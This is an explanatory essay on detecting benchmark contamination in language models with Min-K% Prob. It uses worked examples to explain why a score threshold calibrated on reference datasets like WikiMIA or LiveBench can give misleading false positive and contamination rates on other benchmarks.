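# Why a contamination threshold calibrated on one dataset may not transfer to other benchmarks

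## Min-K% Prob and the threshold in a contamination audit

A contamination audit checks whether a language model's training data included items from a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers that is used to compare models. One common audit tool, Min-K% Prob, gives each item a score that tends to be higher for text from the training data. The auditor then needs a threshold, the score above which an item counts as contaminated. In practice, the threshold often comes from a different dataset than the benchmark under audit, and it may not work equally well on that benchmark.

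Contamination matters because people use benchmark scores to predict how a model will do on new questions. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) compares contamination to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. The students may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who never had them. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, partly because every leading model it probed could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks.

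Contamination can raise a model's score without any gain in skill. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. Scores stayed near the minimum up to about ten copies and jumped to the maximum at around a hundred. The contaminated models, like the clean ones, solved almost none of the problems when the researchers reworded them or changed only the numbers.

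Leaked test items can change how current models rank. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which calls such leaks *benchleaking*, tested four public base models (models before any training as assistants) on 20 benchmarks. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base came first, with an average of 85.17, but it also wrote out many test questions, with answers, that were not in its input. When those items were marked wrong, its average fell to 68.55 and it came last.

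That correction is severe, since the model might have solved some of the leaked items anyway. Min-K% Prob provides evidence only about exposure, which *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) distinguishes from the effect of exposure on the score. To measure that effect, Singh trained models in pairs, giving one model the private answers to half of a set of newly written tasks and its twin the answers to the other half. Having the answer in training raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of task.

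With the training data in hand, an auditor can simply search it for the benchmark's text. Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*, call this the open-data case; GPT-3's developers, for example, looked for runs of 13 words that an item shared with the training data. Outsiders rarely get the chance. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies and found that training data "continues to be opaque". Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta landed in the bottom half even though they release their models' weights. What an outsider can do with such a model is run a text through it and read off the probabilities. (A service that returns only finished text rules this out.)

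### From token probabilities to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To score an existing text, the auditor looks up the probability the model assigned to the token that does come next. The natural logarithm of that probability is the token's log-probability, which is 0 for a probability of 1, about −0.7 for 0.5, and about −4.6 for 0.01. Training raises the log-probabilities of tokens in the training text, so these values can provide evidence of what the model was trained on.

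The simplest score is the average log-probability over the whole text. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed averaging over only the most surprising tokens:

$$\text{Min-K\% Prob}(x)=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{x_i\in\text{Min-K\%}(x)}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the text, Min-K%$(x)$ is the set of the k% of its tokens with the lowest probability, and $E$ is the number of tokens in that set. The hypothesis is that an unseen text is likely to contain a few outlier words to which the model assigns very low probability, while a text from the training data is less likely to. Most tokens in fluent text are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on it, so averaging over all of them reduces the difference. Shi and colleagues tried values of k from 10 to 50 on a held-out set, found that 20 worked best, and used it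 for everything else. A k of 20 is still the usual choice.

The question "What is the boiling point of ethanol in kelvin?" has ten tokens if each word and the question mark count as one token each. The probabilities below are invented for two models, one that never trained on the question and one that did.

| Token | Probability, not trained on | Log-probability | Probability, trained on | Log-probability |
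|---|---|---|---|---|
| What | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| is | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0.45 | −0.80 |
| the | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.65 | −0.43 |
| boiling | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.08 | −2.53 |
| point | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| of | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.93 | −0.07 |
| ethanol | 0.03 | −3.51 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| in | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.35 | −1.05 |
| kelvin | 0.04 | −3.22 | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| ? | 0.80 | −0.22 | 0.90 | −0.11 |

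With k = 20, the score uses two of the ten tokens. For the first model these are "boiling" and "ethanol", and the score is (−3.91 − 3.51) / 2 = −3.71. For the second they are "boiling" and "What", and the score is (−2.53 − 2.30) / 2 = −2.41. The gap between the models is 1.30, about twice the gap from averaging all ten tokens, which gives −1.64 and −1.01.

A higher score therefore means a more familiar text. (The pseudocode in Shi and colleagues' appendix uses negative log-probabilities, which reverses the direction, so the sign is worth checking before reusing a published threshold.) But a text can be familiar even if the model wasn't trained on that exact text. A question made up entirely of common words, for example, has few improbable tokens, and Ravaut and colleagues point out that such a text can outscore one that was in the training data.

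Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, replaced each token's log-probability with its distance from $\mu$, the log-probability that the model's own prediction leads one to expect at that position, measured in standard deviations $\sigma$ of the same prediction:

$$z_t=\frac{\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\mu_{x_{<t}}}{\sigma_{x_{<t}}},\qquad \text{Min-K\%++}(x)=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{lowest }k\%}z_t$$

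The text's score is again an average over the lowest k%, this time of the $z_t$ values.

### Members, non-members and the AUC

A text that was in the model's training data is a member, and one that was not is a non-member, or clean. The detector flags every text whose score lies above the threshold. Two rates describe how well that goes: the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags. Suppose an auditor has ten texts of known status, with these made-up scores:

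| Status | Scores |
|---|---|
| Members | −2.1, −2.6, −3.0, −3.5, −4.2 |
| Non-members | −2.8, −3.3, −3.7, −4.0, −4.6 |

The two groups overlap, so no threshold sorts them perfectly. A lower threshold catches more members and accuses more clean texts:

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Texts flagged in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.7 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 10 |
| −3.2 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 4 of 10 |
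| −3.9 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 7 of 10 |

The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold, and the area under it is the AUC. The AUC is also the probability that a random member scores above a random non-member. The ten texts make 25 pairs of one member and one non-member, and the member scores higher in 18 of them, so the AUC is 18/25, or 0.72. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

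That count depends only on the order of the scores, not on any threshold. Adding 0.6 to all ten scores preserves their order, so the AUC stays at 0.72, but the threshold of −3.2 now flags three of the five clean texts instead of one. An auditor therefore cannot use a detector's AUC to choose a threshold, or to check whether one that worked on an earlier set of texts is still suitable.

The made-up scores were chosen to give an AUC of 0.72, the average that Shi and colleagues reported for Min-K% Prob in 2023 across five models on WikiMIA, their collection of older and newer Wikipedia articles. The best competing method averaged 0.67. Because they used AUC, they wrote, "we don't need to determine the threshold", which is correct for comparing methods. They also reported a second measure, closer to what an auditor would experience. When the threshold was set so that 5% of non-members were wrongly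 flagged, Min-K% Prob correctly flagged 22.2% of members on average.

These figures date from the method's introduction and are a poor guide to how well it works now, partly because WikiMIA's members and non-members also differ in age. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took both groups from the same shuffled stream of training text, using text from before a given point in training as members and text from after it as non-members. On five Pythia models, whose training data is public, Min-K% Prob had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.50, no better than chance. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Shi et al. who introduced Min-K% Prob, matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality. Min-K% Prob averaged an AUC of 0.66, but only 0.57 on text from the first and largest stage of training. Min-K%++ averaged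 0.56, and the best of the 15 methods that need no labelled examples reached 0.68.

Benchmark questions can be easier to detect than ordinary web text if training was intense enough. The 2023 team inserted 200 examples from each of several question sets into a small corpus and trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on it. The AUC averaged 0.86 over four sets, ranging from 0.74 on TruthfulQA to 0.98 on IMDB film reviews. It depended heavily on the learning rate, the size of the adjustments that training makes to the model. At a tenth of the original rate, the AUC on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions fell from 0.91 to 0.64.

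### When an audit needs a threshold

The AUC can be enough for comparing detection methods, but an auditor usually needs more, because the people who commission or read an audit want to know whether a particular question leaked or what percentage of the benchmark did. Ravaut and colleagues describe researchers who used Min-K% Prob to pick out leaked items in two popular benchmarks, GSM8K and MMLU, and then rewrote those items. To do this, the researchers had to decide whether each item had leaked.

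To estimate the percentage of a benchmark that is contaminated, an auditor can apply the threshold to each text and report the share that scores above it. In the example above, half of the ten texts are members, but the auditor would report 20%, 40% or 70% contamination, depending on which of the three thresholds was used.

Shi and colleagues needed a threshold when they moved from comparing methods to investigating whether OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on copyrighted books. They set it using 50 books that ChatGPT appeared to have memorised and 50 first published in 2023, too late for the training data. They drew 100 snippets of 512 words from each book and chose the threshold that classified the most snippets correctly. Then they applied it to 10,000 snippets from 100 other books and reported the share of each book's snippets that were flagged as its "contamination rate". The rate was above one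 half for nearly 90% of the books. The AUC on the validation books was a respectable 0.88, but the contamination rates depend on whether the threshold fitted to those books was also right for the other 100, which the AUC does not measure.

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) compares the average score of a whole benchmark with the average for clean items, rather than classifying each item separately. A difference too small to show that any single question is contaminated can still be detectable across a large benchmark. However, the test needs clean items that resemble the benchmark, so it also depends on an outside reference, and it can't show which questions are contaminated.

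Zhang and colleagues describe the threshold $\lambda$ in their decision rule only as "case-dependent". To choose it well, an auditor needs scores from texts already known to be in or out of the model's training data. Nobody outside the developer knows this for the benchmark under audit, so auditors have turned to datasets where dates seem to show whether a text was in the training data, such as WikiMIA or LiveBench, a benchmark that its makers keep updating with recent questions.

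## Setting a threshold on WikiMIA or LiveBench and applying it elsewhere

The dataset that supplies the threshold is the reference dataset, and the benchmark under audit is the target benchmark. Taking a threshold from one to the other involves five steps:

1. Choose a reference dataset.
2. Score its texts with the model under audit.
3. Pick a threshold from those scores by some rule.
4. Score the items of the target benchmark with the same model.
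5. Report the flag rate, which is the share of items that score above the threshold.

Suppose the reference set has 200 questions written after the model's release, and the auditor picks a threshold that only ten of them (5%) exceed, say −3.0. If 180 of the target benchmark's 1,000 questions score above −3.0, the flag rate is 18%, and the auditor might report that 18% of the benchmark leaked. This is a transferred threshold, because the auditor set it on one dataset and applied it unchanged to another.

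The auditor has to score the reference with the same model, because scores differ so widely between models that a threshold copied from a paper about another model would be useless. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average Min-K% Prob on WikiMIA of −5.65 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and −14.22 for Google's gemma-7b.

This procedure needs only one pass through the model per text, and the auditor needs neither the training data nor a second model for comparison. It also fixes the threshold before anyone sees the target benchmark's scores, so nobody can adjust it to get a convenient flag rate. *RuBLiMP* (2024), a benchmark of paired Russian sentences, lacked that safeguard. It scored candidate sentences with 25 models, then searched for a threshold at which 1,000 pairs of each grammatical type passed as unseen by every model. With enough candidates,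 that search can succeed regardless of what the models were trained on, because a high enough threshold clears every sentence.

### WikiMIA

Shi and colleagues built WikiMIA from Wikipedia pages about events, since nobody can describe an event before it happens. For non-members, they collected event pages created after January 1, 2023, and removed those with little prose, such as pages titled "List of ..." or "Timeline of ...", which left 394. For members, they drew 394 older event pages at random, though their paper gives the date limit for these as 2017 in one sentence and 2016 in another. They also had ChatGPT paraphrase the texts to test whether detectors still work on reworded text.

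Because short texts are harder to classify, Shi and colleagues cut the pages to lengths of 32, 64, 128 and 256 and reported results for each length separately. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), a later paper that tests on WikiMIA, gives these lengths in words. An auditor who cuts target items to the same number of tokens will therefore usually get shorter texts than WikiMIA's.

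The labels in WikiMIA are inferences from dates. The old pages count as members because developers commonly train on Wikipedia, and the new ones count as non-members because the models came out before the events. Both inferences work only for models released in a certain period. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) used WikiMIA on OPT, Pythia, Llama and GPT-NeoX because these models came out after 2017 and before 2023. A model trained in 2024 or later may have seen all 788 pages. Shi and colleagues planned to keep adding newer events, but an auditor who runs the original set on a current model has no good reason to treat either half as unseen.

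### LiveBench

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley et al., 2024) is designed to rank models on questions too new to have leaked. The 2024 version has 1,000 questions across 18 tasks in six categories: maths, coding, reasoning, language, instruction following and data analysis. Some tasks use recent material, such as competition problems, newspaper articles, film synopses and the abstracts of scientific papers. Scripts generate others, including logic puzzles. Each update replaces about a sixth of the questions, mainly from the oldest and easiest tasks, so the whole set turns over in roughly six months. New questions stay private for a month.

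LiveBench gives an auditor questions that are presumed non-members, but no known members. The presumption holds only for models whose training ended before the questions came out. The private questions are the safest choice, but outsiders can't get them until publication, when developers can start training on them too. White and colleagues change the generating scripts at each update to make the questions different and harder. Two releases can therefore give different thresholds for the same model, so an audit should name the release it used.

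A few of the 2024 coding questions date from November 2023, and the questions from the AMC, an American school maths contest, are lightly edited versions of problems from that same month. White and colleagues concede that "a limited fraction of LiveBench is likely contaminated on all recent LLMs". Shihab and colleagues describe a stricter standard, under which clean material should postdate the model's training data or be provably absent from it, with exact records of its origin and with near-duplicates removed.

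### If the model has seen some of the reference

Members hidden among the supposed non-members usually push the threshold up. The five made-up non-members in the previous section score −2.8, −3.3, −3.7, −4.0 and −4.6. Suppose an auditor uses their average, −3.68, as the threshold. If the model had trained on two of these texts, and this had raised their scores from −3.7 to −2.7 and from −4.6 to −3.6, the average would be −3.28. A leaked question that scores −3.5 is above the first threshold but below the second, so an audit using the second would miss it.

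The rule of choosing the most accurate threshold is less sensitive to this error. Let $b$ be the share of supposed non-members that the model trained on, and assume that they score like other members. The FPR that the auditor measures is then $(1-b)\,\text{FPR}+b\,\text{TPR}$. If the two groups are the same size, the measured accuracy is

$$\tfrac12\left(\text{TPR}+1-\text{measured FPR}\right)=\tfrac12+\tfrac{1-b}{2}\left(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}\right)$$

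As long as $b$ is below 1, the threshold that maximises this expression is the same as with no mislabelled texts, but the peak is lower and so harder to locate in a small sample. When $b$ is 1, accuracy is one half at every threshold, so the rule has no basis for choosing one. This happens with WikiMIA when the model trained on both halves. Any peak in the measured accuracy then comes from chance or from some other difference between the old pages and the new ones.

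### Rules for picking the threshold

For their audit of copyrighted books, Shi and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest accuracy. *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack* (2024) instead balances the two error rates by maximising the geometric mean, $\sqrt{\text{TPR}\times(1-\text{FPR})}$. This is zero if the threshold flags everything or nothing, and high only if the detector does reasonably well on both members and non-members. Both rules need known members, so an auditor can't use either with LiveBench alone.

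Setting a threshold at a fixed false positive rate (FPR) requires only non-members. Papers on detection often use 5%, as *Gap-K%* (2026) does on WikiMIA. With 394 non-members, 5% is about 20 pages, so the threshold depends on a few unusually high scores. *TSFMAudit* (2026), which audits time-series forecasting models, goes further and sets the threshold at the highest score of any dataset known to be clean, a rule it calls the "do-not-accuse-the-innocent" principle. This threshold tends to rise as clean datasets are added, because a larger set is more likely to include an extreme score.

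An auditor can also set the threshold at the mean of the non-members' scores plus some number of standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, adding 1.64 standard deviations gives an FPR of 5%, and adding 2 gives about 2.3%. With other distributions the same formula gives a different FPR, so it's safer to count how many non-members score above the threshold.

The table applies these rules to the ten made-up texts from the previous section, five members and five non-members. With five non-members, the smallest nonzero FPR is 20%, so the table uses 20% instead of 5%.

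| Rule | Threshold | Needs known members? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | −2.7, −3.2 or −3.6 (tied) | Yes |
| Highest geometric mean | −3.2 or −3.6 (tied) | Yes |
| FPR of 20% | −3.3 | No |
| Highest clean score | −2.8 | No |
| Clean mean plus 1 standard deviation | −3.0 | No |
| Clean mean plus 2 standard deviations | −2.3 | No |

A threshold of −2.3 flags one of the ten texts and a threshold of −3.6 flags six, so the auditor needs to state the rule as well as the reference. Known members are useful even when the rule doesn't require them, because the auditor can't estimate the TPR without them. At a 5% FPR, Min-K% Prob detected only about a fifth of the members in WikiMIA, so a low flag rate can result from either a weak detector or a clean benchmark.

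*PaCoST* (2024), which proposes a competing contamination test, sets a Min-K% threshold without any reference. It describes the threshold as "hard to choose" and flags an item if its least likely 20% of tokens have an average probability above 0.1. With the original score, this rule missed the leaked items in a deliberately contaminated model because the model hadn't trained on the instruction part of them. An adapted score did much better, but in effect it detected correct answers instead of contamination, since it also flagged clean questions that the model answered correctly.

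### The book audit

The book audit by Shi and colleagues is a well-documented case of a transferred threshold, although it used neither WikiMIA nor LiveBench. They set the threshold on 50 apparently memorised books and 50 from 2023, then applied it to 100 others from Books3, a collection that includes copyrighted works. The audited model was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. The threshold flagged every snippet in seven of the 100 books, including Maria Àngels Anglada's *The Violin of Auschwitz*.

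The reported contamination rates are sound only if the reference labels were right for the audited model. They probably were, but the evidence that the 50 older books were members came from ChatGPT, a different model from the same company. The memorised books also had to score like ordinary books in the training data. Books that a chatbot can recite tend to be famous, and websites often quote them, so the audited model may have memorised them much better than a book that appeared only once in its training data. If so, the threshold was too high and the audit understated contamination.

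For the threshold to transfer, the 2023 books also had to score like Books3 books that the model was not trained on. This assumption is more worrying, because the 20 books with the highest contamination rates came out between 1987 and 2018. If older prose is more predictable to the model even when it wasn't in the training data, the threshold flags too many snippets.

If the scores of members and non-members in the reference follow normal distributions of equal width, the AUC of 0.88 implies that the best threshold wrongly flags roughly 20% of clean snippets. For that effect to raise an unseen book's flag rate to 50%, the book's snippets would have to score about 0.8 standard deviations higher than those from the 2023 books. Differences of that size do occur. Under the same assumption, the AUC of 0.72 on WikiMIA corresponds to a gap of about the same size, some of which may come from the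 pages' dates. But for nearly 90% of the books to have flag rates above 50%, the shift would have to be larger still. GPT-3 probably did train on many of these books, but the flag rate for any single book is not a reliable estimate of how much of it was in the training data.

### Audits that used WikiMIA or LiveBench

Sun and colleagues took thresholds from both WikiMIA and LiveBench. They deliberately contaminated clean models to test whether rewriting a benchmark's questions undoes the effect of contamination. To find clean models, they first screened 14 candidates on four benchmarks with Min-K% Prob and two other tests, and kept only those that passed every test.

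Sun and colleagues counted a model as contaminated on a benchmark if its average score there reached a threshold. For GSM8K (school maths), the threshold was the model's average score on LiveBench. For ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU (general knowledge) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), it was the model's average score on WikiMIA. This rule gives one verdict for the whole benchmark and no flag rate. It flagged three of the 56 combinations of model and benchmark: Llama-3.2-1B, gemma-7b and OLMo-7B, all on ARC-Challenge. The table gives the scores of these three models and of two that passed.

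| Model | ARC-Challenge | WikiMIA | GSM8K | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −7.97 | −8.72 | −7.19 | −5.29 |
| gemma-7b | −14.11 | −14.22 | −12.29 | −10.62 |
| OLMo-7B | −8.27 | −8.27 | −7.50 | −5.75 |
| Falcon3-10B | −8.45 | −7.83 | −7.71 | −5.28 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | −7.19 | −6.59 | −7.90 | −7.60 |

OLMo-7B's two averages are equal to two decimal places. More seriously, the verdicts depend on which reference is used for which benchmark. With WikiMIA as the reference for GSM8K, six of the 14 models would have counted as contaminated instead of none, and three of those six are among the ten models that Sun and colleagues kept as clean. With LiveBench as the reference for ARC-Challenge, all three flagged models would have counted as clean, and Yi-1.5-6B would have counted as contaminated.

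LiveBench also has a higher average than WikiMIA for 12 of the 14 models. If scores mainly reflected membership, we would expect WikiMIA to have the higher average, since half of it consists of old Wikipedia pages and LiveBench consists of questions chosen to be new. LiveBench's text seems to be more predictable to the models for some other reason, which makes it a lenient reference for GSM8K.

Comparing averages can also miss a partial leak. If a tenth of a benchmark leaked and the leak raised each of those items' scores by 1.0, the benchmark's average would rise by only 0.1. Sun and colleagues had two other tests to fall back on. Those tests also flagged gemma-7b and OLMo-7B, so Llama-3.2-1B was the only model they rejected on Min-K% Prob alone.

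*Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers* (2025) tests how well language models analyse the grammar of sentences. To check whether its three test sets had leaked, the paper compares them with WikiMIA, which it uses as an example of text that a model has probably seen. It reports Min-K% Prob with the sign reversed, so a higher number means a less familiar text. Llama-8B averaged 7.13 on WikiMIA and between 8.95 and 9.59 on the test sets, and the paper concludes that the sets were unlikely to have been in the model's training data. But one of the sets is in Chinese while WikiMIA is in English, and a model can find one language harder to predict than another without having seen either text. Shi and colleagues also chose half of WikiMIA's pages to represent unseen text.

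Some researchers compare benchmarks directly instead of setting a threshold. *Measuring Taiwanese Mandarin Language Understanding* (2024) introduces the TMLU benchmark and compares it with a similar one, TMMLU-plus, using a sample of 2,000 questions and six base models. TMLU was less familiar to all six, which the paper takes as a sign that fewer of its questions had leaked. This comparison in effect uses TMMLU-plus as the reference, so the conclusion depends on the two benchmarks being about equally predictable to a model that has seen neither.

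Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024), in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, wanted to apply Min-K% Prob to eight benchmarks but found that its inventors had published no threshold. They could not use the AUC instead, because computing it requires knowing which items leaked. They also questioned the assumption behind WikiMIA that a model has seen everything that predates it. They ended up reporting the mean and standard deviation of the scores for 100 items from each part of each benchmark.

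Samuel and colleagues' figures for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, again with the sign reversed, range from 6.53 on the test questions of DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark, to 11.58 on the test questions of AG News, a set of news items to sort by topic. For the five benchmarks where they scored both training and test questions, the two averages differ by at most 0.39. A threshold of 9 would classify all of DROP, GSM8K, MMLU and the coding benchmark HumanEval as familiar, and all of ARC-Challenge, AG News, BIG-Bench Hard and the IMDB film reviews as unfamiliar. Leaks might happen to divide the benchmarks the same way, but differences in the kind of text are a simpler explanation.

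## How a shift in scores changes false positives and reported contamination

A threshold's error rates may change when an auditor applies it to a different dataset, because two sets of texts can score differently even if the model has trained on neither. A systematic difference that is not due to membership in the training data is called a distribution shift, and it can result from differences in date, topic, length or question format.

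### When the error rates carry over

Let $F_0(t)$ be the share of clean texts that score at or below $t$, and $F_1(t)$ the same share for members. The error rates at a threshold of $t$ are then, as in the general treatment in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018):

$$\text{FPR}(t)=1-F_0(t),\qquad \text{TPR}(t)=1-F_1(t)$$

The reference and the target each have their own $F_0$ and $F_1$. An FPR measured on the reference therefore holds for the target only if

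$$F_0^{\text{target}}(t)=F_0^{\text{reference}}(t)$$

at the threshold in use. For the TPR to carry over, the two member distributions must agree there as well. Accuracy depends on both rates, so it needs both conditions, unless the two errors happen to cancel.

The auditor can measure only the reference side of this equation. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) studies a similar problem in privacy audits, where the available non-members may not resemble the training data. It tries to reconstruct the missing score distribution for non-members that do resemble the training data.

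Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, raise a further objection to claims about a single text. They define the FPR for a text as the probability that the test would flag it if the developer had trained the model without it. In their example, a model trained without one particular text gives it a low loss (equivalent to a high score) half the time, depending on chance in training, while every other clean text gets a high loss. The FPR for this text is therefore 50%, even though the FPR measured on the other texts is zero. This matters less for a benchmark's overall flag rate, which depends on the average FPR over its clean items, but an auditor can't rely on that average to claim that a particular question leaked.

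### The same threshold on shifted scores

Suppose the scores in the reference are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of −8 for clean examples and −7.5 for members. For an FPR of 5%, the auditor sets the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the clean mean, at −6.355. This threshold flags 12.6% of the members. The detector's AUC of 0.64 is weak but plausible, since Min-K% Prob averaged 0.66 on OLMo-Detect.

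The table shows how the threshold performs on targets whose scores differ from the reference.

| Target | FPR | TPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 5% | 12.6% | 0.64 |
| All scores 1 higher | 26% | 44% | 0.64 |
| All scores 1 lower | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.64 |
| Clean standard deviation 1.5, nothing else changed | 13.6% | 12.6% | 0.61 |

If every score is 1 higher, the clean mean moves to −7 and the threshold is 0.645 standard deviations above it. The detector then flags about one clean item in four instead of one in twenty. If every score is 1 lower, it flags almost no clean items and almost no members.

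A shift of 1 is not extreme for Min-K% Prob. Sun and colleagues reported average scores for Llama-3.2-1B on LiveBench and WikiMIA that were 3.4 apart. The effect on the false positive rate depends on the spread of the scores as well as the gap between averages.

In the table's last row, the clean average is still −8, but the FPR is nearly three times what the auditor intended. An auditor who compared only the clean averages of the reference and the target would miss this. Conversely, datasets with quite different clean scores can have the same FPR at one threshold but not at others. Clean scores with mean −8.82 and standard deviation 1.5 give the same 5% FPR as the reference at −6.355, but at −7.158 their FPR is about 13%, compared with 20% for the reference.

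The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't reveal a shift that moves them all by the same amount, as with the ten made-up texts earlier. For this reason, *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) describes the AUC as a measure of a classifier's potential predictive ability, not of its actual value in a given application. An auditor could achieve that potential on the shifted target by raising the threshold by 1, but would first have to know about the shift.

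Accuracy can be even more misleading. With equal numbers of members and non-members, a threshold of −6.355 gives 54% accuracy on the reference and 59% on the target whose scores are 1 higher. Accuracy improves because the detector is so weak that a threshold with a 5% FPR is far above the most accurate one, and the shift moves the scores up towards the threshold. The FPR can therefore rise fivefold while accuracy increases and the AUC stays the same.

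Real shifts can also change the AUC, because they may affect members and non-members differently. Shi, Xiang and colleagues compared OLMo-Detect with a version in which the members and non-members also differed in distribution. Every method's AUC changed significantly in at least three of the seven domains, and the largest change for each method ranged from 0.09 to 0.42. The direction was hard to predict. On OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, the shift raised the AUC of a perplexity score by 0.29 and lowered that of a compression-based score by 0.31. A high AUC on a reference dataset whose members and non-members differ in distribution may therefore reflect that difference, and even a correct AUC does not indicate the FPR on other datasets.

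Shihab and colleagues' audit protocol includes a related check of how close two clean distributions are. They compare the scores of clean items in a contaminated training run with those in an uncontaminated run, and require the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic) to be below 0.15. The gaps in their latest experiments were between 0.046 and 0.103.

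A limit of 0.15 on the gap between the cumulative score distributions would be loose for a transferred threshold. If the whole gap occurred at the threshold, the false positive rate could be almost 20% instead of 5%. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, a gap of 0.15 corresponds to a shift of 0.38 standard deviations, which would raise the false positive rate to about 10%.

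### Why a larger reference does not help

Even without a shift, a threshold set on a sample of clean texts won't have an FPR of exactly 5% on new ones. With WikiMIA's 394 non-members, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times0.95}{394}}\approx0.011$$

or 1.1 percentage points, so the true FPR is probably between 3% and 7%. Four times as many texts would halve the standard error.

The shift in the example adds 21 percentage points to the FPR, about 19 times the standard error. More reference texts would only bring the threshold closer to −6.355 and the target's FPR closer to 26%. Even a shift that raises scores by only 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation, increases the FPR from 5% to 6.1%, which is as large a change as a typical sampling error at WikiMIA's size. A confidence interval computed from the reference accounts for sampling error but not for the shift.

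Larger samples can make a significance test more likely to mistake a shift in scores for contamination. LLM Dataset Inference, for example, combines several membership scores and then uses a t-test to check whether a suspect set scores higher than a set known to be clean. With 1,000 texts in each set, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in the combined score would typically give a p-value of about 0.01. This is below the method's usual cutoff of 0.1, so the test would report contamination.

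Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, used this method on OLMo 2, whose developers disclose its training data. They compared the training questions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, with the test questions. OLMo 2 had trained on neither set, but the method wrongly flagged the training questions of both benchmarks at all three model sizes tested. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, style or construction.

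The method did much better when both sets came from the same part of the Pile, the public corpus used to train the Pythia models. In those tests, it was right in 28 of 32 cases and produced no false positives. These results don't measure the FPR of a Min-K% threshold, but they suggest that even two halves of one benchmark can differ enough to cause false positives.

### From flagged items to a contamination rate

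An audit report usually gives one number for the whole benchmark. If a share $a$ of the items leaked, the flag rate is

$$\text{flag rate}=a\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-a)\cdot\text{FPR}$$

with both error rates taken on the target. Shihab and colleagues start from the same idea, treating a benchmark's scores as a mixture of a clean distribution and a member distribution. They also have to assume that neither distribution changes with $a$. Training on one benchmark item could make other items from that benchmark more predictable, and then the clean distribution would no longer be clean in the relevant sense.

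With no contamination, the flag rate equals the false positive rate. An auditor using the flag rate to estimate contamination would therefore report 26% for the target whose scores are 1 higher, even if the model had seen none of it. The auditor would report only 12.6% for a benchmark that leaked completely but whose scores matched the reference, and so would wrongly rank the clean benchmark as more contaminated.

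Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal when one language model grades the answers of others. The grader's error rates can differ between the graded models, so using the same rates to correct two models' scores could rank the worse model higher, with high apparent confidence.

### Correcting the flag rate

If 10% of a benchmark leaked and its scores match the reference, the flag rate is 5.8%. Solving the equation above for $a$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

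$$\hat a=\frac{\text{flag rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the estimator with a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 94.1% of infections and wrongly flagged 3.1% of uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates gives an estimated prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the validation study, which had only 32 uninfected participants.

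The correction works if the error rates are right for the target. An auditor with a transferred threshold has only the reference's rates. Suppose that 10% of the benchmark leaked and all its scores are 1 higher than in the reference. The flag rate is 0.1 × 44.2% + 0.9 × 25.9% = 27.8%, and the correction gives

$$\hat a=\frac{0.278-0.05}{0.126-0.05}\approx3.0$$

This would mean that 300% of the benchmark leaked, which is impossible. With the target's own rates, the same formula gives the correct 10%.

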